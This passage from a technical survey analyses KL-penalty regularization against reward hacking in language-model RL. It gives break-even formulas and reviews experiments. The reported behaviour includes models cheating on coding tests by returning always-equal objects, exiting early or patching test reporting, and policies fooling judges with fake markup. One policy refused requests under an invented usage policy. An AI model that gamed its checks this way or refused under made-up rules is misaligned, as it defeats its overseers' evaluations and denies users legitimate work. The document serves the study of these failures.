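When the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the odds match those of the reference policy for any β. A pass/fail checker gives the same reward to an honest solution and to a cheat that fools it, so the penalty gives the honest solution no advantage. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the optimum as a filter, meaning that training raises the share of responses that pass but doesn't change their relative proportions.

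Suppose the reference policy solves a task honestly 1 percent of the time and cheats successfully 2 percent of the time. The optimal policies are as follows.

| β | Honest passes | Cheating passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 12.4% | 81.4% |
| 0.2 | 27.4% | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 33.3% | 66.6% | 0.1% |

Cheats make up two thirds of the passes in every row, so a penalty strong enough to keep them rare keeps honest solutions rare too. With a weak penalty, cheating grows from 2 percent of responses to 67 percent. The KL never exceeds log(1/0.03), or about 3.5 nats, so a drift monitor would show little.

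The result holds for each prompt separately, and Li and colleagues warn that figures pooled over prompts can change even when nothing has changed within any prompt. For example, the reference policy might solve prompt A honestly half the time and never cheat on it, but cheat on prompt B once in a hundred attempts and never solve it honestly. With equal numbers of attempts on each prompt, cheats make up about 2 percent of all passes. Once training has pushed both pass rates close to 100 percent, they make up about half.

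With a pass/fail checker, the largest share of responses an exploit can reach on a prompt is its share of the reference policy's passes on that prompt. Suppose the reference produces an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If it solves the prompt honestly 10 percent of the time, the exploit stays below 0.1 percent of responses at any β, because honest solutions make up nearly all the passes. The same exploit can reach 99 percent on a prompt that the reference solves honestly once in a million attempts. Auditors should therefore check hard prompts first.

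The odds change if honest passes earn slightly more reward than cheats. Deducting 0.01 from each detected cheat shifts the odds towards honesty by a factor of exp(0.01/β), which is 1.3 at β = 0.04 and 22,000 at β = 0.001. Tiny differences in reward can therefore determine the outcome when the penalty is weak. If a reward model happens to score cheats 0.01 higher than honest passes, the odds shift towards cheating by the same factor.

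GX-Chen and colleagues regard the unchanged odds as a defect, because correct but unusual solutions stay unusual. They adjust the rewards of high-scoring responses so that the optimal policy produces all of them equally often. If the checker accepts some exploits, this would make a one-in-a-million exploit as likely as the most common honest solution.

### The break-even coefficient

Now take a prompt so hard that honest success is negligible. The exploit has reference probability p and earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. The optimal policy uses the exploit with probability

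p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

This equals one half when exp(1/β) = (1 − p)/p, so the break-even coefficient is

β = 1 / ln((1 − p)/p)

Below this value, the optimal policy uses the exploit more than half the time. For p = 1/10,000, ln 9,999 is 9.21 and the break-even β is about 0.11. Few developers would accept an exploit in half of all responses, so the table also gives the β that limits the exploit to 1 percent of responses.

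| Reference probability of the exploit | Break-even β | β that holds the exploit to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.46 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1 in a million | 0.072 | 0.11 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.048 | 0.062 |

Published coefficients mostly lie between 0.001 and 0.04, below every value in the table. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy uses the exploit in most of its responses if the reference policy produces it more than once in 72 billion responses. At β = 0.001, the threshold is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly the probability of generating one particular 1,000-token text when each token has a 37 percent chance. The penalty does cap how often the optimal policy uses an exploit, but for the 1-in-10,000 exploit at β = 0.04, that cap allows it in all but about one in seven million responses.

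The break-even β is proportional to how much more reward the exploit earns than the alternatives. If a reward model scores the exploit 3 points higher instead of 1, the break-even β is 0.33 instead of 0.11. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the underlying formula on a toy problem with a common response type that earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one that earned 1. The formula predicted a switch from the common type to the rarer one at β = 0.132, and the trained policies switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

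### From the optimum to a real run

These calculations describe the best possible policy under the objective. A finite run may not reach that policy, because it may never sample the exploit or may end too soon. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) found that PPO and GRPO earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL.

A run can also miss the optimum in the exploit's favour. Li and colleagues consider plain gradient ascent with no penalty and separate parameters for each prompt. If two responses earn the same reward, the logarithm of their odds changes in proportion to

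(probability of the first − probability of the second) · failure rate

The ratio of the more common response to the rarer one grows, so in the earlier example cheats would come to make up more than two thirds of passes. Real models share parameters across prompts, which can raise or lower that fraction.

Reward normalization changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, s, but doesn't divide the KL term, so the effective coefficient is β times s. For a pass/fail reward, s never exceeds 0.5, so the effective coefficient is at most half the published β. In a group of 16 with a single pass, s is 0.24, and a published β of 0.04 is effectively about 0.01. If a developer instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalizing, the division scales both and the effective coefficient is still β.

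Replacing the reference policy during the run weakens the penalty further. If each stage reaches its optimum, the next one multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(1/β) again. With a fixed reference, a β of 0.22 holds the 1-in-10,000 exploit to 1 percent. After one replacement, the exploit's probability at the optimum rises to about 50 percent, and after a second to 99 percent. With repeated replacements, the penalty delays the exploit but no longer caps its probability. DeepSeek replaced the reference 25 times while training R1-Zero.

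Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the optimal policy's behavior without training it. An auditor samples responses from the reference policy and weights each one by exp(R/β), divided by the average of that quantity over the sample. The weighted average of any other score then estimates the optimal policy's average on that score. Scoring a known exploit as 1 and everything else as 0 gives an estimate of the exploit rate. The method cannot detect an exploit missing from the sample, and when rewards vary continuously and β is small, one or two top-scoring responses receive nearly all the weight.

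### Reward errors with heavy tails

The break-even calculation assumes that rewards have a ceiling. Without one, the size of rare errors can matter more than β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error may be light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, or heavy-tailed, for example with a chance of exceeding x that falls like x⁻³.

The proof for heavy tails constructs a policy that exploits errors at almost no cost in KL. Choose a high threshold t, raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, and leave the policy's behaviour otherwise as it was. Those responses score at least t, so they raise the average proxy reward by about c or more. The KL is roughly

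(c/t) · log [(c/t) / tail(t)]

where tail(t) is the reference policy's chance of scoring above t. If the tail is x⁻³ and c is 10, a threshold of 1,000 means exploiting the error in 1 percent of responses, at a KL of 0.15 nats. A threshold of a million means exploiting it in one response in 100,000, at 0.0003 nats, for at least as much reward. With the light tail e⁻ˣ, the same gain costs about 10 nats however high the threshold. The closed-form optimum breaks down too: under a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists.

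Nearly all of this policy's responses are ordinary, so its true reward barely changes. A developer can close the loophole by bounding the reward, as a pass/fail checker does automatically. The drawback is that bounding removes real differences between large values. For example, if a trading agent is rewarded with clipped profits, a ruinous loss may be penalized no more than a large one.

For light-tailed errors, *Catastrophic Goodhart* has an encouraging theorem. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β shrinks. Independence is a demanding condition. In one of the paper's counterexamples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is large only for mediocre responses, those with quality between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet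 selecting for ever higher proxy scores picks out mediocre responses, because only they have errors large enough to reach such scores. (The paper gives the limiting quality as 0. It is 1, since very high scores favour the top of the mediocre range.)

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts that a Llama chat model had written. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but its log-probability was about −1,340. Using it in 1 percent of responses would cost 13.35 nats and gain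 only 0.019 in reward. (The paper prints 0.026, which does not follow from its own figures.)

This is reassuring about one failure in two small models. It does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization in ordinary reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the cause is dependence between error and quality. A light tail is therefore no evidence that a KL penalty will protect the true reward.

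### A reference policy that imitates people

The reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate human text, and developers have more reason to trust the people who wrote the text than the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model takes it 0.5 percent of the time. A policy identical to the model then has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the people.

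Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program behaves like a person until some unprecedented event and then maximizes reward. It has predicted all past behaviour as well as the correct explanation has, so the imitator cannot rule it out. Its weight relative to that explanation depends only on how much longer its description is. In an unfamiliar situation, a policy can therefore switch to behaviour that earns near-maximal reward while adding no more than roughly that extra length to its KL divergence from the imitator. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

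No real model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a student's replies. The base model also wrote the student's lines. They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the penalty was "swamped and ignored". A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They switched to a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

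With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. The first few empty replies used most of the budget. After that, the base model also assigned high probability to empty replies, so continuing added almost no KL. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's conversations 89 percent of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had empty replies at least as often, although the KL per token was lower. This is a good reason to limit KL per response or per episode instead of per token.

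Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. A policy that stays close to this reference is guaranteed to stay close to the demonstrator. When the plausible models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

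### Small policy changes and long plans

There is a broader argument that small changes to a policy make for a safer optimizer. Game-playing systems of the 2010s searched for whatever raised the score and often found bizarre strategies. Language model fine-tuning starts from a policy that imitates people, then reinforces behavior that has already earned reward. An agent trained to make a web page load faster would learn to compress the images. Although an empty page loads fastest, the agent would not delete the page's contents unless it had tried something similar and been rewarded.

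The KL penalty depends on how far the model's text departs from what the reference policy would write, regardless of how harmful the outcome is. Suppose the penalty coefficient β is 0.02 and two exploits each earn a reward of 1. The first is a 50-token string of gibberish in which each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the reference policy. Always producing it adds 460 nats of KL, for a penalty of 9.2. The second is a plan to tamper with the tests, which the reference policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. Always choosing it adds 6.9 nats, for a penalty of 0.14. The penalty therefore rules out the gibberish but not the tampering, since the text that follows the decision to tamper can be fluent, natural prose that adds little KL. At β = 0.001, the penalty for the gibberish falls to 0.46, so it no longer rules out either exploit.

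The argument for small changes keeps some force against strategies that need many improbable decisions in a row, because their costs add up.

### Chi-squared penalties

KL is lenient towards rare exploits because it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Chi-squared divergence grows much faster:

χ²(policy ‖ reference) = Σ (policy(y) − reference(y))² / reference(y)

Always using an exploit with reference probability p gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1. For p = 1/10,000 that is 9,999, against 9.2 nats of KL. Repeating the optimization with β times this divergence as the penalty gives an exploit probability of

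p · (1 + (1 − p) / 2β)

provided β is at least p/2. At β = 0.04 the 1-in-10,000 exploit grows 13.5-fold, to 0.14 percent of responses, where the KL penalty allowed it to take over almost completely. Even at β = 0.001 it reaches only 5 percent.

The drawback of a chi-squared penalty is that a rare honest solution can grow no faster than a rare exploit. Responses with equal rewards still keep their relative odds from the reference model, because the growth factor depends only on reward. Chi-squared suits a pipeline meant to adjust existing behaviour much better than one meant to train new reasoning skills.

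*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a guarantee based on this divergence. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and σ the proxy's standard deviation there. If r is positive, a new policy must beat the reference on true reward whenever its gain in proxy reward exceeds

σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²

For example, a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 must gain at least 0.6 standard deviations for each unit of √χ². The divergence compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, so it reflects differences in consequences as well as wording. In benchmark environments with exploitable rewards, penalizing this kind of divergence gave higher true reward than penalizing differences in action probabilities, and the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL penalty.

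The guarantee covers less than an auditor may want because, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, this framework counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below the reference policy's. A policy that exploits the proxy half the time would still satisfy the guarantee if it improved enough the rest of the time. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies chi-squared regularization to methods that train directly on preference data. It bounds how far the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy, and the bound is tighter when the data cover the comparison policy well.

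Other distances can be worse than KL at ruling out exploits. Cohen and colleagues examined total variation, which measures how much probability moves but not where it goes. Under a limit of 10 percent, a policy can use the highest-reward exploit in 10 percent of its responses, however rare that exploit was before.

### How the code estimates KL

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates KL from the tokens the policy samples. Two estimators are common. With π for the policy's probability of the sampled token and ref for the reference policy's, they are

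k1 = log(π/ref)

k3 = ref/π − 1 − log(ref/π)

Both estimators average to the correct KL, and k3 usually varies less. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and a correct average does not ensure a correct gradient. The gradient depends heavily on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, as PPO pipelines usually do, or adds it to the loss and differentiates it, as in GRPO. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the four combinations of estimator and placement on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with fresh samples at each step.

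| Estimator and place | Average effect on the policy | Training in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | The intended KL penalty | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None, only added noise | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | A distorted penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | A penalty on KL in the opposite direction | Stable |

Differentiating k1 removes the reference policy from the formula and leaves a term that averages to zero, as Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. A configuration file can therefore list a reasonable β for a run that had no KL penalty. They found several open-source projects that differentiate KL estimates. They also point out that a token-by-token penalty in the loss doesn't account for how an early token leads to drift later in the response.

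Shah and colleagues got better accuracy from k1 in the reward than from k3 in the loss, but they did not measure exploits. When the samples come from an older version of the policy, none of the four combinations gives the exact gradient.

Using k3 in the loss deserves the most attention because GRPO made it popular. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly each version of the penalty pulls back on a sampled token. With k1 in the reward, the pull is log(π/ref), which keeps growing as the token becomes more likely. With k3 in the loss, it is 1 − ref/π, which levels off at 1. If a token's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the pull is 8.5 with k1 in the reward and 1.0 with k3 in the loss.

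The opposite direction of KL also has a different optimum, which both GX-Chen and colleagues and Tang and Munos give:

optimal(y) = β · reference(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards still keep their odds, but the break-even calculation changes completely. This divergence penalizes the policy for abandoning what the reference used to do and hardly registers what replaces it. If a rare exploit with reward 1 takes over a share q of responses, the penalty is about −β · log(1 − q), and the balance of reward and penalty is best at

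q = 1 − β

for any β below 1. The exploit's rarity has dropped out, and the break-even β is about 0.5 whether the reference policy cheats once in a thousand responses or once in a trillion. At β = 0.04, the intended KL penalty would hold the one-in-a-trillion exploit to 7 percent of responses, and the reversed penalty lets it reach 96 percent. GRPO applies k3 to individual tokens in text that the current policy wrote, so the calculation fits best where a single token decides whether the response will cheat.

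## The KL penalty: experiments where it held and where it failed

In a real run, a KL penalty may have a larger or smaller effect than the break-even calculation predicts. Experiments that train the same model with different values of β have given conflicting results. In some, every value led to similar exploitation. In another, the model became nearly useless when trained without a penalty but improved when trained with a penalty.

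### Runs where the penalty changed little

The oldest result comes from the 2022 gold-reward experiments, in which Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several penalty strengths. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but at any given KL, penalized and unpenalized policies had the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues compared the penalty's effect to early stopping.

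On this evidence, a KL penalty helps only if it is the right strength to keep the policy near the peak of the gold-reward curve. A weaker penalty lets the policy drift past the peak, and a stronger one stops the policy before it gets there. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. This may be because a policy penalized for drift favors whatever raises the proxy reward most per unit of KL, which can include exploits. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly kept PPO's default settings.

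In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a much stronger proxy. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. The largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, scored responses without reasoning first. On new examples, its agreement with the gold judge was 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

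They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the 14B judge with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five settings led to similar exploitation, with the gold judge's scores falling during training, even though the strongest penalty was five times the coefficient OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In runs without a penalty, larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but every policy trained against a judge of this kind was exploiting it heavily by the end.

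The same work exposes a weakness in gold judges. Liu and colleagues also trained policies without a KL penalty against judges that reason before scoring, and their gold scores kept rising. One 8B policy had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The researchers read 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, and it still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. Researchers who see gold reward rise in a KL experiment therefore still need to read the responses.

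Exploits in programming are easier to recognize. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on competition programming problems in a sandbox with three deliberate weaknesses. A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by exiting with a success code before the tests finished, or by adding a file that changes how the test software reports results. The prompt described these cheats and told the model not to use them. The models were Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion), each trained with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

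All four models learned to cheat at most of these settings. In one run, the 32B Olmo model learned to cheat and later stopped. In a wider sweep on that model, with β up to 0.1, lower values led to cheating sooner. This suggests that the penalty delays cheating, at least over the range of values that developers normally use. A KL penalty can also change how much a model's written reasoning reveals about an exploit, so auditors should count cheats in the submitted code.

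The break-even calculation predicts these failures. After GRPO-style normalization, passes and failures are at least 2 units of reward apart. If honest solutions are negligible, then with a gap of 2 and β = 0.02, the optimal policy mostly cheats unless the reference policy cheats less than once in e¹⁰⁰ attempts. With β = 0.1, the strongest penalty in the judge experiment, the threshold is about one in 500 million. That figure is only a rough guide because the judge's scores were continuous, but continuous scores also make an exploit easier to reach, since the policy can approach it in small steps.

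### Runs where the penalty helped

Ackermann and colleagues found a case where the penalty made a large difference. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In one version of the reward, a rule compared the final answer with the known one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge was given the problem, the correct answer and the response, and rated correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled this rating to a maximum of 2 points, and good formatting could add up to 3 more. The penalized runs used β = 0.05, a value they carried over from other experiments without tuning.

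The table shows true accuracy on test problems. The last column covers gradient regularization, which is an alternative to the KL penalty and steers training away from steep peaks in the reward.

| Policy and reward | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 56.2 ± 1.0% |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
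| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, training against the judge lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. The policies that fooled the judge wrote extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the judge gave them high scores even though it had been given the correct answer. With the KL penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5 percent.

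That is a difference of more than 50 points, but it comes from one run of each kind. Only the 0.5B figures are averaged over three seeds, and there the penalty's 3.5-point advantage with the judge is about as large as the variation between seeds. With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the 1.5B model. The penalty can therefore rescue a run when the judge is easy to exploit, but lower performance when the checker is sound.

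The same group also tested the penalty in chatbot training, using instructions from AlpacaFarm. They trained reward models on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano, an OpenAI model, and used the same model to judge how often the final policy beat a reference response. This time they tuned β, trying five values from 0.03 to 0.15 for the two smaller models and only 0.05 and 0.1 for the largest.

| Policy | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
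|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points. All the runs used early stopping, yet those without a penalty still did not catch up. This suggests but does not establish that the penalty does more than early stopping, because the penalized runs were reported at the best of several values of β, which slightly inflates their results.

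Differences between reward models mattered more than the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues ran the pipeline three times for the 1.5B model, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. The penalized runs reached win rates of 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 percent, with the highest from the run that used the most accurate reward model. A developer with a weak reward model may therefore gain more from improving it than from adjusting β.

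### When the reference policy is worse than the trained one

The researchers in these experiments could not calculate an exploit's exact probability, because a language model has too many possible responses. Li and colleagues made the calculation possible by using a small task, single-digit multiplication, with 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers. Their policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, and they computed the probability of every answer at every step.

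For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. In one condition each problem had its own wrong answer, in another all 64 problems shared the same one, and other conditions fell in between. The total number of errors in the checker stayed the same, so an ordinary audit that counts false positives would rate all these checkers equally.

Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44 percent of the time, and about 13 percent of its accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a KL penalty cut that share to 2.5 percent and raised accuracy to 97 percent. When one wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share rose to an average of 16 percent and accuracy reached only 84 percent.

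This happens because all the problems share one set of weights. If the model answers "37" to a problem whose checker accepts it, the update makes "37" more likely on other problems too. If another problem's checker rejects "37", that update makes it less likely on all of them. Updates from the other problems therefore counteract an error that only a few checkers accept, but not one that every checker accepts. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each problem its own copy of the network, after which the number of problems sharing an error made almost no difference.

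Whether an error spreads also depends on how often the model already makes it on each problem. In a simplified analysis, a wrong answer becomes more common when the problems that accept it hold a share of its total probability larger than the model's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so an error can spread early and shrink later. This analysis captures one of several influences. It correctly predicted the direction of the other problems' effect on an individual problem 70 percent of the time.

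The final share of accepted answers that were wrong averaged 16 percent across ten seeds but ranged from 2 to 56 percent. The median was 11 percent, slightly below the starting share, so a developer who trained once could easily have concluded that the flaw was harmless. With the same checker and a learning rate three times higher, the shared error grew in all ten seeds, by an average of 60 percentage points, while errors confined to one problem still shrank. At still higher rates, those errors grew too.

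Li and colleagues then added an exact KL penalty and tried six values of β. When each wrong answer was confined to one problem, β = 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level. Here that was more cheating than with no penalty, because unpenalized training had nearly eliminated it. Accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. A drop of this size is expected, because at β = 0.3 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by e^(1/0.3), about 28. A problem that the reference policy passes 5 percent of the time therefore ends at only about 60 percent.

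The unchanged-odds result explains why the penalty could increase cheating. The penalty pulls the mix of honest and cheating passes back towards the reference policy's mix, which protects against cheating only if training would otherwise have shifted the mix towards cheating. The experiment is tiny, and the researchers planted the errors during an earlier stage of training, so its percentages will not carry over to large models, although the direction of the penalty's pull should, because it follows from the mathematics.

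### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Reward | Policy size | β | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model | 1.2B | Several values | Same gold reward at the same KL |
| Liu and colleagues | 14B judge | 8B | 0.001 to 0.1 | Similar exploitation at every value |
| Coding runs, 2026 | Tests with planted weaknesses | 7B to 120B | 0.005 and 0.02 | Cheating at most settings |
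| Ackermann and colleagues, maths | 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 0.05 | Accuracy of 55.5% instead of 1.9% |
| Ackermann and colleagues, chat | Reward model | 0.5B to 3B | 0.03 to 0.15 | Win rate up 4 to 9 points |
| Li and colleagues | Checker with planted errors | 0.0001B | Six values | Return to the reference policy's mix |

The type of reward does not separate the successes from the failures, since both include reward models and judges. The published coefficient does not separate them either. In the two judge experiments, the range that failed against the 14B judge includes the 0.05 that worked against the 1.5B judge. Both groups also put the KL term in the loss, so its placement cannot explain the difference.

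The penalty's effective strength may explain part of the difference in results. Liu and colleagues divided rewards by their standard deviation within each group, and Ackermann and colleagues did not. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.3 on Liu's 0-to-9 scale, the published β of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.015 on that scale. In Ackermann's maths experiment, β kept its full value of 0.05, and the total reward was at most 5 points. Relative to the range of rewards, the penalty in the maths experiment would then be six times as strong.

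Model size explains little about why the penalty held in some experiments and failed in others. Cheating appeared in the coding runs at sizes from 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the maths experiment, the penalty helped the larger policy far more than the smaller one, so there is no sign that it works only for weak models. However, every success in the table comes from a policy of 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not extend to frontier models.

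Competition from honest responses is the best explanation. In the maths experiment, the 1.5B model could already solve 37.5 percent of the problems, and any judge that works at all gives correct solutions high scores. If the exploit earns no more than a correct solution, the penalty preserves the odds between them, and strange markup presumably started out far rarer than correct solutions. The 0.5B model started at only 3 percent accuracy, so honest solutions offered less competition and the penalty did little.

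Without that competition, the penalty should have failed in the maths experiment too. At β = 0.05, an exploit that scored 2 points more than every other response would dominate the model's output unless its reference probability was below e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 in a billion billion. The coding runs came much closer to this situation. The researchers had removed the problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one attempt, which made honest passes rare, and the prompt told the models how to cheat.

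Other runs from the same project support the idea that an exploit's starting frequency matters. In these runs, the researchers removed the hints from the prompt and instead trained the models beforehand on documents describing the cheats. Both Olmo models still learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. β was zero throughout, so a KL penalty could not have caused the difference. The GPT-OSS models learned to cheat readily once the hints were back in the prompt. If the researchers had used a penalty in the runs without hints, they might easily have credited it with preventing the cheating.

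The judge in the maths experiment may have scored certain markup slightly higher than a correct answer. At β = 0.05, an advantage of 0.5 points multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to a correct answer by 22,000, so a penalized run might still deteriorate later. The maths result is evidence that the penalty gave protection over the length of that run, but a single pair of runs cannot show whether it capped the exploit or only delayed it.

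### Resetting the reference policy

Replacing the reference policy during training, as DeepSeek did, may also improve on the ordinary penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, usually resetting the reference policy every 200 steps, and compared the results with training under a fixed one. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The figures show how often this gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

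| Policy | Before training | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the Pythia models, the researchers tried β between 0.03 and 0.10 with a fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. The larger values make sense because k completed stages with coefficient β have the same optimum as a single stage with β/k. Five stages at 0.3 therefore allow as much change as one at 0.06.

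Resetting the reference model and weakening the penalty have the same optimum, but resets gave better results when the researchers compared the two on Pythia 1B. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, as the calculation predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed β matched it. A schedule that lowered β at each stage while keeping the original reference beat a constant β but also fell short of resets. Moving the reference changed the relation between gold reward and KL, whereas the 2022 finding was that changing β does not.

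The proposed reason is that the policy settles into a flatter region of the reward during each stage. After a reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient (how steeply the average reward changes with the model's weights) grows large, then shrinks once the reward levels off. The reward model also becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses, so it is more reliable at the start of the next stage. These improvements come after the reward has stopped rising, which is why longer stages worked better and why resetting at the first sign of stagnation loses some of the benefit.

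Resets did not help everywhere. They brought no gain for the largest Qwen model in the summary test, and they beat the ordinary penalty at only one of three model sizes in the chat test. They also remove the cap on how often the policy uses a known exploit. Resets are useful because they keep a learned reward model accurate for longer.

### Gradient regularization

If flatness is what helps, training can aim for it directly. Gradient regularization drops the KL penalty and maximizes

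average proxy reward − γ · (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength. In practice the code computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again for the same responses. The difference between the two shows how sharply the reward surface is curving, and the update uses it to steer towards flatter ground. This is cheap. In one setup, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the extra calculation lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

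The theoretical argument rests on an assumption about the true reward, namely that two similar responses should have similar quality. Suppose the true rewards of two such responses can differ by at most a, but the proxy separates them by more than a larger amount K. The proxy must then be wrong about that pair. If such pairs make up a share s of those the policy produces, the proxy's average error in predicting preferences, measured in nats above the best possible, is at least

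2 · (σ(K) − σ(a))² · s

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. With K = 3, a = 0.5 and s = 10 percent, the excess error is at least 0.022 nats. A policy resting on a flat part of the proxy produces fewer such pairs, so this source of error shrinks.

Gradient regularization scored higher than the KL penalty in every row of the maths and chat tables above. The maths comparison is not quite even, because the gradient-regularized runs used a higher learning rate and the researchers tuned neither β nor γ for that task. In the chat test they tuned both methods for the two smaller models, and the lead there was only 1.6 points. In the run with the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better than either method.

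The method is weak against flat exploits, where small changes to the response leave the reward unchanged. For example, a test suite that accepts any program with an early exit gives full marks to thousands of variations on the same cheat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect regions and could even cause exploitation there. The judge in their maths test had a sharp flaw, triggered by particular markup, which is the kind of error the method suits best. The proof also assumes that responses vary continuously, although text is discrete.

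### Restricting the direction of updates or repairing the reward

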